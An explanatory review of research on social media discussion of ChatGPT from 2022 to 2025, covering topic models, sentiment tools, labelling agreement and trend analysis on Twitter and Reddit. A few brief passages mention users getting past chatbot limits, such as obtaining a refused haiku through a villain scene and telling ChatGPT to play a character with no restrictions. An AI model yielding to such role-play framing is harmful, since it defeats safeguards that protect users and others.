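# Studies of social media discussion of ChatGPT and other chatbots, 2022 to 2025

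## What these studies are and how they work

Since the end of 2022, researchers have used social media to study how the public has received AI chatbots. They download posts that mention ChatGPT or its rivals, sort them by subject and mood, and count and compare the posts in each category. This systematic sorting of texts is called content analysis, and either people or software can do it. Some studies cover three days of tweets and others cover three years of a Reddit forum, but most use the same few tools.

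### ChatGPT and the dates that recur

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. A person types a message and it replies in prose, verse or computer code. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI then trained the model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. *The ChatGPT bot is causing panic now* (Heaton, Clos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the launch version was built on a model called GPT-3.5 and could answer follow-up questions, challenge mistaken premises and refuse some requests.

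It spread very fast. Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, cite an estimate of 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after the launch. "ChatGPT" is the name of the product, and OpenAI has changed the model behind it several times, so two posts written a year apart may concern quite different software. These events come up again and again (the OpenAI release dates are those in the timeline that Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, compiled):

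- 30 November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT. The forum r/ChatGPT opens on Reddit a day later.
- February 2023: Microsoft announces a chatbot for its search engine Bing, using OpenAI's technology. Users soon report meeting an emotional character called Sydney, which was Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 13 May 2024: OpenAI releases GPT-4o, a model to which some users became attached.
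- 20 January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering and that anyone may download.
- 7 August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5 and at first withdraws GPT-4o.

The posts also matter outside opinion research because some of them end up in language models' pretraining data, the text a model learns from before its maker shapes it into an assistant. This data comes largely from the web. Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues noted in *TweetEval* (2020) that models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 already had some 38 gigabytes of Reddit-derived text in their training data. A model trained after 2022 can learn from posts in which people praise a chatbot, mock it, trade tricks for getting past its limits and argue over whether it has feelings. It may pick up an idea of what an AI assistant is like from these posts.

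### From a search term to a dataset

Suppose a student posts this in December 2022: "It SUCKS that my professors won't let us use #ChatGPT!!! Their lectures are horrible. It taught me recursion in ten minutes." The post is invented, but the steps it would go through are ones these studies use.

A study's search terms and dates determine which tweets it includes. Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022), in *I think this is the most disruptive technology*, collected English tweets containing the word "ChatGPT" from 5 to 7 December 2022. Koonchanok and colleagues used a public dataset of tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT from 5 December onwards. Heaton and colleagues found that "ChatGPT" alone returned too many tweets to analyse, so they searched for longer strings such as "chatgpt algorithm", "chatgpt model" and "chatgpt @openai". Their search would miss a student's #ChatGPT tweet complaining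 about a lecture, which the other two could include. People who write "chatgpt algorithm" are probably more interested in how the system works than people who complain about a lecture, so the choice of search terms affects which topics a study finds.

On Reddit, researchers can instead collect posts from a whole forum. Dai and colleagues collected the posts in r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025, including those that did not name the chatbot. Access to data also affects what researchers collect. The tweets that Koonchanok and colleagues analysed stop in June 2023 because Twitter changed its rules on who could download data.

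Researchers then remove repeats and spam. Haque and colleagues dropped retweets and duplicates, which cut about 18,000 tweets to 10,732. Koonchanok and colleagues also looked for near-duplicates with MinHash, a technique for estimating how similar two documents are, and filtered out advertisements, many of them for cryptocurrencies, that used the popular hashtag to attract readers. They defined bots as the 1% most active accounts and removed those, a rule of thumb that also excludes very active human users and misses bots that post less often. Their dataset shrank from 462,980 tweets to 314,645.

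Dai and colleagues used a lighter filter for Reddit. They excluded deleted posts, posts by moderators, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments, which left 137,154 posts. The student's 21-word post would be long enough, but it would be excluded if nobody had replied.

### How software finds topics

A topic model groups texts by the words or meanings they share, without anyone naming the groups in advance. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced the older of the two methods in common use, known as LDA. It treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. The probability of finding word *w* at any given place in document *d* is then

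P(*w* | *d*) = Σₖ P(*w* | topic *k*) × P(topic *k* | *d*)

where the sum runs over all the topics. Say the student's post is 70% an education topic and 30% a programming topic, and "recursion" makes up 1 in 10,000 words of the education topic and 40 in 10,000 of the programming topic. The model gives "recursion" a probability of 0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.004, or 0.00127. Nobody supplies these numbers. The software adjusts both sets of probabilities until they fit the words in the whole collection, and words that keep turning up in the same posts, such as "essay" and "student", end up prominent in the same topic.

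Before running LDA, researchers strip the text down. Haque and colleagues put everything in lower case, removed punctuation, links, emojis and very common words, and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms. They also removed "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "AI", which appeared too often to help distinguish one tweet from another. The student's post would become something like "suck professor let use lecture horrible teach recursion ten minute". LDA ignores word order, so its input is called a bag of words. It would treat "ChatGPT beats my professor" and "my professor beats ChatGPT" as the same text.

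Researchers have to choose the number of topics. Haque and colleagues tried numbers from 5 to 60 and compared coherence scores, which estimate how closely related a topic's words would seem to a human reader. The scores were relatively high for 9 to 12 topics. They then read 15 random tweets from each topic at each of those settings and chose 9. Researchers also name the topics, and the names are what most readers of a study remember. One topic had "write", "student", "paper" and "essay" among its top words, and after reading a sample of its tweets the team called it "Impact on Educational Aspects". Someone else could have called it "cheating" or "help with homework".

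The newer method is BERTopic (Grootendorst, 2022). A language model turns each post into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The student's post would lie close to one saying "my tutor is useless, the bot explains loops far better", although the two share hardly any words. A second program compresses the vectors to fewer dimensions, because distances between points become similar in very high dimensions. A third finds dense clusters of points, and each cluster becomes a topic.

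Only after that does BERTopic look at individual words, in order to describe each cluster. It scores every word *t* in every cluster *c* by

W(*t*, *c*) = tf(*t*, *c*) × log(1 + A / tf(*t*))

Here tf(*t*, *c*) is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, tf(*t*) is the number of times it occurs across all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. A word scores high if it is common in one cluster and rare elsewhere. "Professor" would score high in a cluster about teaching, while the second factor lowers the score of a word like "ChatGPT" that occurs in every cluster.

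LDA gives every post a mixture of topics, however poor the fit, whereas BERTopic can leave a post out as an outlier and often does. In the study by Koonchanok and colleagues, 48.89% of the tweets belonged to none of the 101 topics. The researchers could have assigned these tweets to the nearest topic but left them out to keep the clusters clean, so their ranking of topics describes about half of the tweets.

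Dai and colleagues used a more recent technique, the sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents each post's vector as a combination of a few features, in their case at most four out of 128. They then had a language model compare posts that strongly activated a feature with posts that did not, and propose a name for the difference. After discarding features that were too general, too rare or off their subject, they kept 86.

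### How software labels sentiment

Sentiment analysis means labelling a text as positive, neutral or negative in tone. The simplest tools look words up in a list. The best known of these is VADER. To build its list, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) gathered over 9,000 words, emoticons, abbreviations and slang terms, paid ten people to rate each from −4 to +4, and kept just over 7,500. "Great" scores 3.1, "okay" 0.9, "sucks" −1.5 and "horrible" −2.5.

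Five rules then modify the scores. Exclamation marks and capital letters strengthen a word, and adverbs such as "extremely" or "marginally" strengthen or weaken it. Words after "but" count more than words before it. A negation shortly before a word reverses it, so "isn't really all that great" is scored as negative.

The student's post contains two words from the list. "SUCKS" starts at −1.5, and the capitals lower it by about 0.7. "Horrible" adds −2.5, for a total near −4.7, and the exclamation marks lower that further. VADER then rescales the total to between −1 and 1. Scores of −0.05 or below usually count as negative, scores of 0.05 or above as positive and the rest as neutral, so this post is clearly negative. The sentence about recursion contains the post's praise, but it adds nothing to the score because none of its words is on the list.

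A trained classifier learns from examples instead of using a word list. For Twitter-RoBERTa, Barbieri and colleagues took RoBERTa, a general language model, and trained it further on 60 million English tweets to adapt it to the way people write on Twitter. They then fine-tuned it on about 45,000 tweets that people had labelled positive, neutral or negative. Fine-tuning adds a final layer with one output per label and adjusts the whole network until the highest output tends to match the label people chose. The model's representation of each word depends on the words around it, so "sick" can count as praise in one tweet and as a complaint in another. Unlike with VADER, nobody can look up why a tweet got its label. The labelled tweets also predate ChatGPT, as they came from a series of research competitions that began in 2013.

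XLM-T is a similar model for several languages. In *XLM-T*, Barbieri, Espinosa Anke and Camacho-Collados (2021) took a multilingual model, trained it further on millions of tweets in over thirty languages, and fine-tuned it on labelled tweets in eight. Koonchanok and colleagues, whose dataset included some text in other languages, tested VADER, Twitter-RoBERTa and XLM-T on 1,000 tweets they had labelled themselves. XLM-T came closest to their labels, and they used it for the rest of the dataset.

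The newest option is to ask a general-purpose language model the question in plain English. Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, a post and a property, for instance that the post is about using ChatGPT for emotional support. The prompt contained seven worked examples and asked for a yes or no with a one-sentence reason. They took the majority of three answers. This method needs no large set of labelled examples, and a researcher can ask about anything that fits in a sentence. However, the results can depend on the prompt's wording. Theirs told the model to answer "No" when uncertain, which probably makes the counts too low.

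### Tone and stance

VADER labels the student's post negative, and a good trained classifier might too. That label correctly describes the tone, but the student is angry at the professors and is defending ChatGPT. Stance is the attitude a text takes towards a named target, and this post has a favourable stance towards ChatGPT and a hostile one towards the lectures. A chart of "negative sentiment about ChatGPT" based on these labels would wrongly include the post.

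Researchers distinguished stance from sentiment well before ChatGPT. The TweetEval collection, by Barbieri and colleagues, lists stance detection and sentiment analysis as separate tasks with separate data. One of its sample tweets scorns people who hate feminists, and its stance towards feminism is "in favour". A stance classifier needs labelled examples for its particular target, and the targets in TweetEval are abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton. In December 2022, researchers who wanted a stance classifier for ChatGPT had to label examples first, whereas a sentiment tool was free to download and ready to run. That is probably the main reason so many of the early studies measured tone. The difference between sentiment and stance matters most when users are angry because they like the product, as when a company withdraws a model they are fond of.

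### Checking by hand and counting over time

Most careful studies include some human labelling. Haque and colleagues labelled sentiment entirely by hand, after trying an automatic tool and disliking its results, partly because it ignored the screenshots attached to many tweets. They labelled 100 tweets from each of their nine topics, with two people on each sample, and settled disagreements by discussion. They counted tweets that mixed praise and criticism as "neutral". In VADER, "neutral" means a score close to zero, which a tweet with no emotional words would get, so the neutral shares in two studies may not be comparable.

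When two people label the same posts, some of their agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 100 posts into positive and negative. Each calls 80 of them positive, and they agree on 84. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the posts, so κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. The correction matters in this field because one category often dominates, which makes raw agreement look better than it is.

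Kappa usually measures how well the human labellers agree with each other, not how accurate the software is. In the study by Heaton and colleagues, two reviewers judged the sentiment of 140 tweets and reached a kappa of 0.776, which the authors call substantial, but the human labels matched those of VADER, the sentiment software, on only half of the tweets.

After labeling the posts, researchers sort them by date and look for changes around events like those listed above. Heaton and colleagues plotted an average VADER score for each week. Dai and colleagues tracked the share of each day's posts that had a given feature, because the number of posts in r/ChatGPT varies a lot. Shares can also mislead. If a new image tool prompts many posts about pictures, the share about programming drops even if programmers post as much as before. Dai and colleagues checked for this and found that the total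 number of posts did not follow the trends they reported.

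## The first months of ChatGPT on Twitter

Researchers began downloading tweets about ChatGPT within days of its launch. Twitter suited them because it still gave academics bulk access to posts and many of its users shared screenshots of their conversations with the chatbot. Haque and colleagues stopped collecting on 7 December 2022, a week after the launch, and released a paper that month. Others waited longer and gathered hundreds of thousands or millions of tweets. Researchers agree fairly well on what people talked about but disagree on whether the mood improved or worsened.

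### What people used it for

Among the nine topics in Haque and colleagues' three-day sample, entertainment had the largest share of positive tweets, at 92%. One user asked ChatGPT for a scene from the sitcom *Friends* in the style of Shakespeare. Tweets about programming were 81% positive, and many included code that ChatGPT had just written or repaired. Tweets about education were more divided, with 52% positive and 32% negative. The topic with the smallest share of positive tweets, at 38%, was "Q&A Testing", in which people asked ChatGPT questions to see how well it answered. A common complaint was that it gave wrong answers with great confidence.

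Averaged over the nine topics, about 70% of the tweets were positive. This is roughly twice the share that later studies found using software, probably more because of differences in labelling than in mood. A person who can see the screenshot is likely to label a tweet that only shares a funny poem as positive, while a sentiment classifier may detect no opinion in its text.

Taecharungroj (2023), in *What Can ChatGPT Do?*, covered the whole first month. The study ran LDA on 233,914 English tweets and settled on ten topics. To interpret each one, Taecharungroj read only the tweets that the model assigned to it with a probability of at least 90%, which makes for clear topics but ignores tweets that mix several subjects. Three topics were general: news, the technology, and reactions such as "mindblowing". Two concerned the effects on other technology and on people. The remaining five were things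 that ChatGPT could do:

- **Creative writing.** Users shared poems, rap songs and bedtime stories with their own children as the heroes. One could not get a haiku in praise of methamphetamine, but did get a dramatic scene in which a villain writes one.
- **Essay writing.** These tweets were mostly about schools and universities. One user reported that ChatGPT got 35 of 50 questions right on a practice bar exam.
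- **Prompt writing.** ChatGPT wrote the text instructions that people then gave to image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney.
- **Code writing.** It wrote programs, translated them from one programming language to another and fixed bugs.
- **Answering questions.** Most tweets on this topic were critical. As in the three-day sample, the usual complaint was about fluent and confident answers that were false.

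People tweet about the uses that impress or annoy them, so their tweets are not a reliable record of use. Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, got a little closer to actual use by extracting prompts from screenshots that people had tweeted. They recognised ChatGPT's interface by its background colours, ran text-recognition software on the user's message, and recovered 93,623 prompts. The largest clusters were about COVID-19 vaccines (650 prompts), rap lyrics (637), translation (583), role-playing games (547) and rhymed poems (445). The ten largest clusters covered only about 5% of the prompts, so the prompts were very varied. Tweets with playful or work-related prompts tended to be positive, and tweets with prompts about COVID-19 or AI models were less so. This sample is also biased, because people choose which conversations to screenshot.

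### Six peaks of attention

Ng and Chow (2024), in *Powerful tool or too powerful?*, had the largest collection, with 4,251,662 English tweets containing "ChatGPT" from 1 December 2022 to 1 March 2023. To find out which subjects had caused surges of attention, they counted mentions per day, including replies and retweets, and measured each peak's prominence, which is its height above the higher of the low points on either side. A day with 90,000 mentions between lows of 50,000 and 60,000 would have a prominence of 30,000. This measure identifies days that stand out from those around them, even if the overall level is rising.

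They found 23 peaks and kept the six with a prominence above 20,000. For each of these days they read the 100 most-liked tweets along with replies and discussions. In order, the peaks were about:

1. **The launch itself.** ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Enthusiasts thought it might topple the big technology companies, and sceptics pointed to made-up citations and answers that changed from one attempt to the next.
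2. **Uses at work.** People discussed marketing and personal productivity, and technology accounts and bots promoted guides to writing prompts.
3. **Essays and exams.** Teachers disagreed on whether they could tell ChatGPT's essays from those of an average student.
4. **Bias.** ChatGPT would write some things about one political, racial or religious group and refuse to write them about another. Users argued over whether its makers had intended this or whether it was a flaw of a new technology.
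5. **Moral puzzles.** Users made ChatGPT choose between killing one person and killing five, or between using a racial slur and setting off an atomic bomb. Some told it to play a character who had no restrictions. They took the answers as evidence of hidden bias, and others replied that it was pointless to ascribe morality to a program that imitates patterns in text.
6. **What ChatGPT is.** People called it a mirror of humanity, a sophisticated autocomplete and a parrot.

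Within three months, attention had moved from what ChatGPT could do for people to how it behaved and what it was. But that sequence depends on a small number of very popular tweets. Accounts with many followers tend to get more likes and retweets, and a subject that many people mentioned every day in tweets that drew little attention would never produce a peak.

Ng and Chow also listed the most frequent positive and negative phrases for each week. The five negative phrases for the week of 12 December include "stolen artwork", "absolute minimal effort" and "get rich-quick scheme". *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tweet of 10 December whose author had spent a weekend making a children's book with ChatGPT and an image generator, and had published it. Writers, editors and illustrators were furious. One widely retweeted reply,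 from a children's author and illustrator, contains all three phrases and is probably their source. Because Ng and Chow counted retweets, that one reply may have put all three on the list.

### Hopes and fears

People expected ChatGPT to write their marketing copy, business plans and routine code, and some imagined very small teams building valuable companies with it. "Free employee" was among the most frequent positive phrases in the week of 16 January. Taecharungroj found that people also planned to use it for legal documents and research. Many expected it to replace Google because it gave one clear answer instead of a page of links. In the three-day sample of Haque and colleagues, 54% of the tweets about search engines were positive, 15% were negative and the rest were neutral. Doubters in that sample said people would trust answers they couldn't check.

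Work was also the subject of one of the main fears, that ChatGPT might replace people such as software engineers, lawyers, journalists, marketers and storytellers. These worries were often a form of praise, since they rested on the belief that ChatGPT worked well. In the three-day sample from the first week, 75% of the tweets about future careers were positive and 16% were negative. In the longer dataset of Koonchanok and colleagues, however, jobs and cybersecurity were the only topics with mostly negative tweets in the first twelve weeks, and sentiment on both changed little afterwards. "Lawyers" was the only topic in which positive tweets decreased and negative ones increased.

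Other fears concerned how ChatGPT was made and how it might be used. Artists objected that companies had trained AI on their work without asking. The negative phrases that Ng and Chow collected include "fossil fuels" in late December and "outsourced kenyan workers" in mid-January, which refers to the people who labelled training data. Some users in the first week worried that ChatGPT would help terrorists and hackers. None of the nine topics identified by Haque and colleagues or the ten identified by Taecharungroj was about AI escaping human control, so any tweets about this were too rare to form a topic in either study.

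Fears about ChatGPT may have become more specific with time. In *ChatGPT*, Leiter, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 334,808 tweets up to 9 February 2023. They read 20 that their software had labelled as fearful, five from just after the launch and five from after each of three updates to ChatGPT. In nine, the writer found ChatGPT scary because it was so capable. Eight were about a particular concern, such as false information, lost jobs or unethical use, and seven of those eight came after the second or third update, in January or later. The researchers also read 20 positive tweets from around New Year and 20 negative ones from later in January. Of the positive tweets, 14 expressed admiration for ChatGPT and its writing. Of the negative ones, 13 expressed frustration, chiefly over factual errors and how easy its text was to detect. These samples are tiny, but the results match the shift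 in subject that Ng and Chow saw in millions of tweets.

### Did the mood get worse or better?

Leiter and colleagues concluded that opinion of ChatGPT had declined slightly since its debut, while Koonchanok and colleagues concluded that negative sentiment was falling. Both teams used tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT and labelled them with XLM-T, a multilingual sentiment classifier.

Their results are easier to compare on a common scale. Leiter and colleagues scored a negative tweet 0, a neutral one 1 and a positive one 2. The average on this scale is

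average = 1 + (share positive − share negative)

so it depends only on how far positive tweets outnumber negative ones. The weekly average rose to about 1.15 around New Year and later fell to about 1.10. In other words, the lead of positive over negative tweets shrank from about 15 percentage points to about 10. For Koonchanok and colleagues the same lead can be worked out from the monthly shares. In December 35.79% of tweets were positive and 21.75% negative, a lead of 14 points. In June it was 37.97% and 13.94%, a lead of 24 points.

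| | Leiter and colleagues | Koonchanok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 November 2022 to 9 February 2023 | 5 December 2022 to 10 June 2023 |
| Tweets analysed | 334,808 | 314,645 |
| What they removed | Retweets, and 15 accounts that seemed automated | Duplicates, near-duplicates, advertisements, and the most active 1% of accounts |
| Overall result | 30% positive, 52% neutral, 18% negative | 35% positive, 46% neutral, 19% negative |
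| Lead of positive over negative | About 15 points at its highest, about 10 at its lowest | 14 points in December, 24 in June |

Both teams found a lead of about 14 or 15 points in December. The simplest explanation for the later difference in their results is that they stopped collecting data at different times. Leiter and colleagues stopped in early February, before GPT-4 and before most people had tried a rival chatbot. A dip in January followed by a recovery in the spring would fit both results. Leiter and colleagues call the dip mild, and they saw sentiment rise briefly after each update.

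The samples also differ, even though both studies used tweets with the same hashtag. Leiter and colleagues found over 330,000 tweets in ten weeks. The public dataset that Koonchanok and colleagues downloaded had about 463,000 from more than six months, before cleaning, so it probably contained only some of the tweets with that hashtag. Koonchanok and colleagues think their stricter cleaning explains why they ended up with fewer neutral tweets overall.

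Collecting tweets by hashtag also favours certain users. When Rauchfleisch and colleagues searched for "ChatGPT" with or without a hashtag, they got 3.8 million tweets in two months, over ten times as many as Leiter and colleagues found in a slightly longer period. People who add a hashtag usually want strangers to find their tweet, and many of them have something to promote. In the data of Koonchanok and colleagues, marketing became one of the five most frequent topics in January 2023 and remained one in every later month, and tweets about it were mostly favourable. Some of the fall in negative tweets could therefore come from a growing number of positive tweets with tips on using ChatGPT in business, rather than from a change in opinion.

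Both studies found that the share of neutral tweets rose. In Leiter and colleagues' study, neutral tweets replaced positive ones, while the share of negative tweets stayed about the same. In Koonchanok and colleagues' study, neutral tweets rose from 42% to 48%, mainly because the share of negative tweets fell. ChatGPT was becoming an ordinary subject that people could mention without marvelling or complaining. Neither study provides much evidence about the longer run. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) reports that on Reddit, negative posts about OpenAI's models rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% by late 2025.

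### How an average can fall when nobody changes their mind

Disappointment is a common explanation for a dip like the one in January. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025) sets out to test this idea on tweets, using the consulting firm Gartner's hype cycle, a model in which a new technology first raises unrealistic hopes. People then try it, find that it falls short and lose interest, and only later learn what it is good for. The explanation assumes that individual people go from enthusiasm to disappointment.

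The average can also fall without that. Suppose that 40% of the tweets by people who joined the discussion early are positive, and 20% of the tweets by people who joined late. Both numbers stay fixed. In the first weeks, early users write 90% of all tweets, and the overall share of positive tweets is

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 38%

Two months later the late users have arrived in force and write half of the tweets:

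0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%

In these numbers, the share of positive tweets falls by eight points even though nobody changed their mind about ChatGPT. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who is tweeting. A newspaper might wrongly report it as people coming to like ChatGPT less.

The same chart could result if early users became disappointed. If they kept writing 90% of the tweets and their own share of positive tweets fell from 40% to about 31%, the overall figure would go from 38% to 30%. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know who wrote each tweet and when that person first joined the discussion. Leiter et al. and Koonchanok et al. averaged over all tweets in each week or month, so neither trend can show whether anyone's opinion changed.

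### Which occupations liked it

Several teams tried to identify who was speaking from Twitter users' profile descriptions. Koonchanok and colleagues matched the descriptions against lists of job titles and found an occupation for 60% of the tweets they studied. The largest group, arts and entertainment, included writers, journalists and musicians and produced 13% of all tweets. People mostly talked about their own field. The top topic was cybersecurity among computer specialists, education among academics and writing in the arts group.

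Miyazaki and colleagues studied how people in different occupations felt about AI tools. They collected 3,065,972 English tweets, by over a million users, that mentioned ChatGPT or one of several other AI tools, including the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The tweets date from January 2019 to March 2023, and more than half are about ChatGPT. For each of 30 common occupations, the team compared tweets about AI with a random sample of tweets on any subject, because people in some occupations are always more cheerful on Twitter than people in others.

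People in most occupations were more positive about AI than about other topics. Product managers, data scientists, scientists, traders and lawyers were especially keen. Writers, artists and streamers were among the least positive, and illustrators were the most negative by a wide margin, mainly because companies had used their pictures to train image generators. One complaint concerning illustrators was that Stable Diffusion relied on "art theft", so some of the hostility in this dataset was aimed at products other than ChatGPT.

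The team thought that people whose jobs AI could most easily affect might be the most hostile. When they compared sentiment with published scores of each occupation's exposure to AI, they found the opposite, if anything. With survey-based scores, the correlation between exposure and positive sentiment was 0.71, but without the illustrators it fell to 0.47 and was no longer statistically significant. Scores based on the overlap between job descriptions and patents gave a correlation of only 0.26, which was not significant either. The scores also don't distinguish between jobs that AI makes easier and jobs that it replaces.

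Rauchfleisch and colleagues used a much larger set of 3,793,601 tweets about ChatGPT alone, posted by 1,606,270 users from the launch to 1 February 2023. Ordinary sentiment tools did badly in tests on these tweets, so the researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify each tweet's stance, rather than its tone, as favourable, neutral or unfavourable towards ChatGPT and its impact. As a check, one researcher labelled 500 tweets and agreed with the model on 87% of them (kappa 0.78). The instructions counted "concerns" as unfavourable, so a user who found ChatGPT frighteningly good would be counted the same way as one who found it useless. Overall, 31% of the tweets were favourable, 51% neutral and 18% unfavourable.

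They used the same model to infer users' occupations from their descriptions. It returned a code from the official American list of occupations, or no code if the description had too little information. It assigned codes to 493,946 users, who had written 1.4 million tweets. Two authors checked a sample of 200 users, and both considered 89% of the occupations reasonable. The team then looked up each occupation in O\*NET, an American database that rates how much writing, programming and mathematics a job requires. They also inferred users' countries to compare national cultures.

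Users whose jobs need more writing were less likely to post favourable tweets, but no more likely to post unfavourable ones. Each additional point on the writing scale went with about 10% lower odds that a tweet was favourable rather than neutral. A point is a large difference, since most users fell within about half a point of the average. Each additional point on the mathematics scale went with about 9% higher odds of a favourable tweet and 6% lower odds of an unfavourable one. This fits the earlier finding that data scientists liked AI and writers did not, and it suggests that the kind of work matters more than the general degree of exposure to AI.

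### Whether the sceptics came late

Rauchfleisch and colleagues measured the time in seconds from the launch to each user's first tweet about ChatGPT. They fitted a Cox model, which estimates how factors raise or lower the chance of an event at any given moment, here a first tweet. Each point on the programming scale raised that chance by about 10%, while each point on the writing scale lowered it by about 3%. Statisticians, security analysts, programmers and web developers were among the first to tweet about ChatGPT, and technical writers, authors and editors generally did so later.

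They then tested whether users who joined the discussion later were less favourable. They compared each user's average stance, on a scale from −1 to 1, with the day of that user's first tweet, controlling for job skills and national culture. Stance fell by 0.001 for each day later that a user joined, or about 0.06 over the nine weeks of the study. If favourable tweets led unfavourable ones by 15 percentage points among the first users, the lead would be about 9 points among the last. They conclude that the discussion became less favourable because the mix of participants changed, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds.

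The size is plausible, since Leiter and colleagues saw a fall of about 5 points over roughly the same period. But the people tweeting in late January included both newcomers and earlier users, so the arrival of less positive newcomers would lower the average by less than the full 6 points. The comparison is also rough because the two teams measured different things in different samples.

Occupation explains less of this than the authors suggest. Programming skill predicted who tweeted about ChatGPT early but had no clear relation to stance, while mathematical skill predicted a favourable stance but not early tweeting. Only writing skill was related to both, and its effect on timing was small. When the team added the date of the first tweet to their model of stance, the estimate for writing barely changed, from −0.024 to −0.022. People who started tweeting about ChatGPT later were therefore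 less favourable towards it than those in similar jobs who started earlier. They may have been less interested in technology to begin with, as people who take up a new product late often are.

A more serious problem is that people who joined in January could only tweet from January onwards. Suppose everyone was 40% positive in December and 20% positive in January, because of bad news about ChatGPT. Users who joined in January would average 20%, while users who joined in December and tweeted equally in both months would average 30%. The late group would look more sceptical, even though both groups felt the same at every moment and everyone had changed their mind. The average stance per user cannot separate this change of opinion from a change in who was tweeting. Rauchfleisch and colleagues acknowledge that their data are cross-sectional and cannot establish causes, but their conclusion that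 the early enthusiasts kept their opinions needs evidence about the same people at two times.

Miyazaki and colleagues took 100 users from each of the 30 occupations they studied and collected their tweets with the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence from the 60 days before and after they first mentioned one of the AI tools. After the first mention, more of them tweeted about AI, but the tone of their tweets did not change. In separate tests of each occupation, the tone improved in three (illustrators, content creators and data scientists). With 30 tests, one or two such results would be likely by chance.

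This makes it less likely that many users changed their minds, which gives some support to the composition effect. But the tweets were about AI in general, and some of the users had first mentioned an AI tool years before ChatGPT existed. A more direct test would compare the December and January stances of users who tweeted about ChatGPT in both months.

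## Three years of ChatGPT discussion on Reddit

The large Twitter collections end by June 2023, too early to show whether the mood at launch lasted. Studies of the later years can use Reddit, because researchers can still get archives of its posts. Reddit is divided into topic forums called subreddits, where users post, comment and vote posts up or down. Two studies from 2026 each cover about three years of Reddit discussion. Dai and colleagues tracked what people posted about in one subreddit, r/ChatGPT. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, from Delft University of Technology, compared how people in 20 subreddits felt about ChatGPT and its rivals.

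### From posts to trends

The sparse autoencoder that Dai and colleagues used learns its features by compressing each post's vector, *x*, and then trying to rebuild it:

1. The network computes 128 numbers from *x*, one per feature, and sets all but the four largest to zero.
2. It multiplies each of those four numbers by a vector belonging to that feature and adds up the results. The sum, *x̂*, is the rebuilt post.
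3. Training adjusts the whole network to make the error as small as possible over all posts:

error = Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

Here *x̄* is the average of all the vectors. An error of 0 means that every vector is rebuilt perfectly, and an error of 1 is no better than replacing every vector with *x̄*. Since each post may use only four features, the error is smallest when the features stand for subjects that recur in many posts. The invented student's post about recursion might combine a feature for programming, one for education and one for complaints. Posts with more votes and comments carried more weight in training.

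For each feature, the researchers kept whichever of three suggested names best predicted which posts had it. When they replaced the autoencoder with two older techniques, k-means clustering and principal component analysis, they found most of the same features.

To connect the trends with events, they chose 12 OpenAI releases and modelled each feature's share of daily posts as a line that can bend only on those dates:

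share(*t*) = β₀ + Σⱼ γⱼ × max(0, *t* − τⱼ)

The term for release *j* is zero until the release date, τⱼ, and then grows by γⱼ per day, so γⱼ is the change in slope. For example, if a feature stays at 0.7% of posts until OpenAI releases GPT-4o in May 2024 and then gains 0.1 percentage points a month, it will reach 2.5% by November 2025. The software keeps a change in slope only if it improves the fit enough. The team repeated the procedure on 100 random resamples of the posts and counted a change in slope as stable if it appeared in at least half of them.

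If a trend changed in April 2024, the analysis would probably date the change to GPT-4o's release, the nearest of the 12 dates on its list. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without an account on 1 April and introduced a memory feature on 29 April, but neither date is on the list. The researchers say they are not making a formal causal claim.

### How ChatGPT became ordinary

Most features in r/ChatGPT followed the course one would expect of a product that people had got used to. These are some of the larger changes, as shares of all posts:

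| Feature | January 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions about future development | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| How language models represent knowledge | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Mentions of Google search | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Education or studying | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Programming | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Memory features and saved data | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Privacy concerns | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Error messages and technical problems | 3.0% | 7.2% |

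Early users speculated about what kind of thing ChatGPT was and where the technology was going, while later users wrote about what ChatGPT stored about them and how they organised their old chats.

Requests for help changed in a similar way. Dai and colleagues trained a second, tiny autoencoder on the 5,568 posts with this feature to find subtypes. Posts asking how to use ChatGPT or seeking guidance fell from 61% of these posts in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025. Complaints that ChatGPT was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. The researchers conclude that users had developed firm expectations and now noticed when ChatGPT failed to meet them.

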